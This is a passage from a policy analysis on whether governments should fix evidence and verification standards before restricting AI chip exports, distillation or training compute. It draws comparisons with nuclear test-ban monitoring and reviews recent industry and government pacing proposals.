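| Distillation | None aimed at distillation itself | Account records held by the accusers | For accounts, but not for benefit gained | No | Disputed | Accusations and a pending bill |
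| Training limits | None yet | Re-run training, power meters, chip registers | Mostly small experiments | No | Disputed | No agreement |
| Nuclear test ban | Some tests in 1963, all tests in 1996 | Seismic waves, sound, radioactive debris | Yes | Largely, by 1996 | Yes, fallout | Network works; 1996 treaty not in force |

### What the cases have in common

None of the AI cases had all six parts of an evidence standard settled before the restriction took effect. BIS usually stated what a company had to show and what would happen if it lied. It left out how sure officials had to be and how many errors they would tolerate. The data centre conditions in the abandoned AI diffusion rule came closest to a full standard.

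Officials almost always had some way to check compliance, but it often failed to establish the most important fact. For example, auditors could count servers without knowing whether they were real, and a data centre could identify the company that signed a contract without learning who controlled that company.

The nuclear test ban differs from the other cases because outsiders can detect an explosion without the tester's help. Governments also funded monitoring research for decades while they disagreed about the treaty. The H200 licences differ because BIS was easing a restriction, yet it still left most of the checking for later. Haste and weak evidence are therefore not limited to people who want tighter controls.

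The cases are useful for testing the individual steps of the argument, but counting them would not show which order works better. The Commerce Department is central to most of the AI cases, all of them fall within about four years, and some involve no restriction yet. It is also impossible to observe how the same cases would have gone in the opposite order.

### The argument for evidence first

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

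1. If a government restricts something before settling what counts as proof, officials will make avoidable errors and can enforce the rule selectively.
2. A standard written after an accusation looks partisan, because everyone can see whom it would convict.
3. Some hardware has to be designed for checking years before anyone checks it.
4. Allies and rivals are more likely to accept findings they can test themselves.
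5. Governments should therefore settle the evidence standard before they restrict.

The remote access rule supports the premise about errors, because two data centres could both carry out its "robust" due diligence on the same customer and reach opposite decisions. The allegation that the head of BIS pushed staff to approve H200 sales over other departments' objections shows how an open standard allows selective decisions. But BIS could have avoided much of the confusion by publishing a customer standard on the day the rule took effect. The premise shows that a standard must exist by the time enforcement starts, which may be months after officials first decide to act.

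The history of the test ban suggests that partisanship can begin before any accusation. In 1959 there was no ban to break, yet every scientist's view of the seismic data matched their nationality. The scientists already knew which figures would help their governments. A standard therefore has to be set before the parties know whom it favours, which may be long before any accusation.

A limit helps when it is set before a dispute. When the United States accused China of a secret nuclear test in February 2026, the CTBTO could report two small tremors and explain that its network cannot identify tests that small. Nobody could plausibly accuse it of choosing that limit to protect China. For distillation, it is late to choose a neutral threshold. Anthropic has already published counts for named companies, so anyone choosing a threshold can see which companies would exceed it. Z.AI would exceed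 a threshold of one million exchanges but Xiaomi would not, and neither would exceed ten million.

Only some checks need new hardware. A chip needs new security features before anyone can trust its own record of what it computed, but existing H100s can already respond to the timed pings used to check location. Tao Burga's proposal on rebuilding.tech makes the same distinction. Burga considers it reasonable to require location checks on all exported chips, but warns that requiring less mature features could force companies to install technology that does not yet work commercially.

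The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 is the best support for the premise about acceptance. American and Soviet teams measured the same explosions with their own instruments, and a treaty that had already waited 14 years for ratification came into force two years later. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* similarly argues that verification technology would let both countries slow automated AI development without naively trusting each other. But a country can accept a finding and still reject the restriction. The United States and China have had good seismic data for decades but have not ratified the 1996 treaty, and Russia ratified it in 2000 but revoked its ratification in 2023.

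Only the premises about partisanship and hardware support setting the standard before the restriction. The other two would be satisfied if both were adopted together. The argument for setting standards first is therefore strongest for restrictions that depend on new chip designs, such as a training limit, and for disputes in which nobody has yet been accused. It is weaker for a rule on chip sales that officials can check with existing methods.

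### Objections to waiting

Governments often gain the power to demand data only by restricting something. BIS, for instance, had no licence applications from most Malaysian buyers until it required licences for Malaysia in November 2026. A government that waited for good data before making any rule might never get it.

The remote access rule suggests that separating the duty to report from the ban would be a partial answer. American companies can send chips to their own data centres in Malaysia without a licence if the exporter reports the transactions. BIS could ask for similar reports elsewhere before deciding what to prohibit. Tavenner reports that CSET's researchers expect location checks to help BIS write more targeted rules as well as catch smugglers. But a reporting duty still needs a law behind it, and someone would have to check a sample of the reports because companies can lie in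 them.

The objection that more chips would be lost during a delay is harder to answer. The Center for a New American Security's middle estimate was that smugglers took 140,000 chips into China in 2024. If smuggling continued at that rate while officials spent a year on a standard, another 140,000 would arrive, and no government could collect them. A developer who had them all could perform 10²⁷ operations in about seven months, if the chips were H100s running at 40% of full speed. That is the highest training limit in the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared. In practice the chips would be scattered among many buyers, which makes a single large run less likely but recovery even harder.

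This objection supports a temporary hold on large shipments to places where diversion is likely, even before the evidence is complete. It also supports requiring strong evidence before a government approves a large sale, because an approved sale of H200s is as hard to undo as a smuggled shipment. Rentals are different because a provider can cut off a customer the same day, although the customer keeps any weights it has already downloaded.

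A hold may also drive foreign buyers permanently to Chinese suppliers and leave compliant data centres half empty. These risks are the main reason to limit how long a hold can last without evidence.

Companies may also prolong work on a standard they dislike. Some of the trade associations' technical doubts about location checks are reasonable, but a chipmaker earns money from every sale during a review, so it has little reason to finish early.

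Governments can respond by having someone else run the tests and setting a date when a default rule takes effect. These measures work better with a slow company than with an unwilling government, as the long gap between good seismic monitoring and a comprehensive nuclear test ban suggests.

A rival may refuse to share evidence. For trade controls, a standard can set the consequences of refusal in advance. BIS already does this by threatening to restrict exports to a company whose government blocks an end-use check. The threat works on a company that wants more chips, but much less well on Beijing, which held up imports of H200s that Washington had approved.

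The objection largely holds for a training limit. A country can keep inspectors and power meters out of a data centre, whereas North Korea could not stop foreign stations from recording its nuclear tests. Other governments might see the building by satellite but learn little about the training inside it. Each side would have to grant access in return for access to the other's data centres, which requires a political agreement that a technical standard cannot provide.

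### Designs between waiting and acting

A government can choose from at least five designs that fall between finishing the whole standard first and imposing an open-ended restriction.

| Design | Closest example | What it helps with | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any method that meets stated criteria | CSET's advice on location checks | Avoids fixing one technology in law | The dispute moves to the criteria |
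| Trial period | Seismic trials of 1984 to 1996 | Produces error rates | Small trials miss rare errors |
| Deadline with a fallback | Chip Security Act, which has a deadline but a weak fallback | Limits delay | A poor method may satisfy the law |
| Restriction triggered by a finding | Sokhansanj's proposal on distillation | Ties stronger measures to evidence | Nobody may ever make the finding |
| Expiry date | Temporary suspension of BIS's ownership rule | Forces a review | Companies may just wait |

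According to Tavenner, CSET recommends that BIS initially let companies use any location method that meets its four criteria. A new method could qualify later without a new law. The criteria would still need numbers, because "accurate" could mean one false alarm in ten or one in a thousand. The draft rule on rebuilding.tech partly addresses this by calling for location checks to focus on avoiding misses, in which a smuggled chip appears to be somewhere permitted. An agency following it would accept more false alarms and need staff to clear them.

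Researchers could estimate the false alarm and miss rates in a trial. They would have to count data centres rather than chips, because chips in one building tend to fail together. If 60 honest data centres took part and none failed, researchers could be 95% confident that the true false alarm rate was below 5%. Getting that figure down to 1% would take about 300 data centres without a failure, assuming that the participants were typical. To measure the miss rate, researchers would also need sites where people tried to cheat. If government testers hid chips at 20 sites and the checks caught all 20, the miss rate could still be as high as 14%. A few months of testing could therefore reveal that a method is very inaccurate, but could not prove that its error rates are very low.

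Trade associations could use these limits to argue for a much longer trial. How long a trial should last depends on what officials will do with a failed check. A 5% false alarm rate may be tolerable if each alarm leads to a phone call and a visit, but it would be far too high if each alarm made a company lose its licence.

The design of a fallback matters as much as the date. Under the June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act, Commerce could meet its deadline by requiring an audit that only counted stickers. Congress could instead require exporters to the five countries in the remote access rule to accept short-notice inspections, with electronic tests of randomly chosen servers, if no tested method was ready by the deadline. Chipmakers would dislike the expense, so they would have a reason to get cheaper ping checks working first. But BIS would need enough inspectors for chipmakers to take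 the fallback seriously.

For distillation, Sokhansanj would allow stronger measures if a government study found a meaningful safety risk. One question for the study is which kinds of model access matter most, and the answer could narrow any later restriction. The proposal needs a way to measure the risk, a threshold and a deadline. Without the first two, the two sides could disagree about whether any result was large enough to justify restrictions. If the study had no deadline and never ended, the effect would be the same as deciding against restrictions.

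An expiry date makes officials justify a rule again after they have seen how it works. BIS's suspension of its ownership rule ends on 10 January 2027, so the agency has to decide by then whether to extend the suspension. The chip ban in the AI Overwatch Act lasts at least 18 months. If training compute kept doubling every six months, the largest training runs would use eight times as much compute by the end of that period, and a threshold set at the start might be badly out of date. However, smugglers can store chips or postpone orders until a rule lapses, and legislators may renew a rule without looking at the results.

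BIS could combine these designs. It could hold large shipments to one high-risk country for six months, test location checks there during the hold, and let the hold lapse if BIS had not published the error rates by the end. This would give companies a reason to stall the trial, so BIS could keep the hold in place for any company that refused to take part.

### Calls to build the tools before they are needed

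In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement that now has 1,386 signatories. They warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to control. They asked the US government to support international work on technical and political ways to control the pace of automated AI research. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the signatories included senior executives.

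The letter's signatories are asking for a working method first, not a pause, and they do not say what standard of proof it should meet or who should apply it. As The Decoder put it, they want to be able to brake if they have to, and they disagree about much else. One signatory commented that the idea works only if done internationally, and that a bad implementation could make things worse.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, recommends that the United States use its official AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines and prepare verification measures, and that national AI institutes build the technical capacity to verify. Both steps could begin before anyone agrees on a limit. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, gives a political reason for starting now. Nobody has settled what "pacing" means, and Leicht expects governments to attempt it fairly soon, perhaps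 after a serious incident. If nobody has worked out definitions and enforcement by then, politicians will use whatever flawed version is available. The remote access rule, with its three days' notice and undefined "robust" due diligence, suggests this worry is realistic.

### Amodei's proposals

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has made the most detailed proposals from inside the industry. In September, he called for outside evaluators to have employee-like access to every leading AI company, as bank supervisors sometimes have at banks (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei, 2026). He described this as the key step for verifying any promise to slow down, and committed Anthropic to it without waiting for a law. He also proposed coordinating with authoritarian governments as far as possible, "while taking seriously the challenges of verifying compliance".

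*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) followed in November with five principles for legislation: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and government power to pace development more generally. Amodei still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. Under the speed limit, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors. Checking this would require seeing how the company used the model internally, which an embedded evaluator could do by reading its records but a location check could not.

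Amodei would let a qualified agency block models that reach certain capabilities without matching safeguards. According to Parekh (2026), in *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, Amodei prefers this to a cap on research compute because it rewards companies for making models safer. But compliance would be harder to verify than under a compute cap. The UN Scientific Advisory Board found that even developers struggle to verify many properties of their own models, and that compute is one of the most promising things to check. A compute cap would still require someone to separate research from serving customers, but any dispute over that split could at least start from measured compute use.

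Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, supports the evaluators and the waiting period but also wants compute caps and an international deal. Lifland thinks disputed judgements about what to block are unavoidable given the current state of risk assessment. A model from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group where Lifland works, suggests that a 60–90 day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months, with wide uncertainty. Lifland would therefore pause AI research and development as soon as possible and negotiate with China during the pause, so the restriction would come before much of the evidence.

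Amodei also wants chip restrictions now. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei backs the Chip Security, AI Overwatch and MATCH measures in the defence bill. Anthropic has separately argued that policymakers must tighten China's access to compute and disrupt distillation while the American lead lasts. Treating chips differently is defensible because shipped chips cannot be recalled. But the policy would hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so outsiders have good reason to want someone other than Anthropic to judge the evidence.

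Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions the whole plan by asking whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. Karpf grants that commercial competition makes AI riskier, but points out that Anthropic is winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably in September. By December, Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported that people outside Anthropic had received the newer proposals coolly.

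OpenAI's leaders published a different plan on the same day as the November essay. Parekh says they want shared limits on AI capabilities, which companies would raise only as they proved their safeguards, but don't say who would enforce them. OpenAI also disclosed that it had paused training its most capable models in September. Competitors would have to take its word for this unless an outsider had access to its records.

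Voluntary disclosure may provide some evidence before any restriction exists. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier*, reports that Anthropic followed OpenAI in publishing pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Mowshowitz sees pretraining loss as one possible measure of how fast the field is moving. Regulators would need companies to test their models on comparable text before comparing the models' figures, and would need to check the results before imposing a limit.

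### Britain, the critics and China

British Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use the country's G20 presidency in 2027 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. His office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents; independent experts can check how developers manage those risks; and the public can be confident that AI is a force for good. Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting in Miami.

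The British plan introduces a written standard before any binding restriction. It does not mention chips or compute, and the phrase "independent experts can check" does not specify who appoints the experts, what they may see or what happens if they find a problem. Officials could discuss and settle those points while no country is accused of anything.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) questions whether chip controls deserve so much attention. It argues that smuggling is widespread, that better algorithms let developers achieve more with fewer chips, and that Washington changes its policy too often for allies to plan around it. Its main example is DeepSeek, which built a strong model despite the controls, though the article accepts that they do limit Chinese companies' compute. It is unknown how much further DeepSeek would have got with more chips.

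Chatham House would add other layers, including compute thresholds, limits on what people can ask a model, and checks on cloud customers, all shared with allies. Together, the layers would be harder to evade. But each layer needs its own evidence, and customer checks are already among the weakest. Allies would also have to agree on what counts as a violation, or an evader could move to the country with the most lenient definition.

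Chinese officials have mostly responded to American measures. They oppose location checks, denounced the chip provisions in the defence bill, and rejected the distillation accusations as smears. In private talks, however, they said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft. A research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai has examined the commercial interests and political considerations behind Amodei's policy proposals, and sees a gap between American companies' safety claims and their concrete interests. The centre does not speak for the government, but its article shows how people in China might receive a standard written mainly by American companies.

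The US and China have some official contact to build on. In the November essay, Amodei welcomed White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The two governments could use it to warn each other about a dangerous model, but they would need a separate agreement on inspections or data sharing to learn how many chips the other had or what those chips were being used to train.
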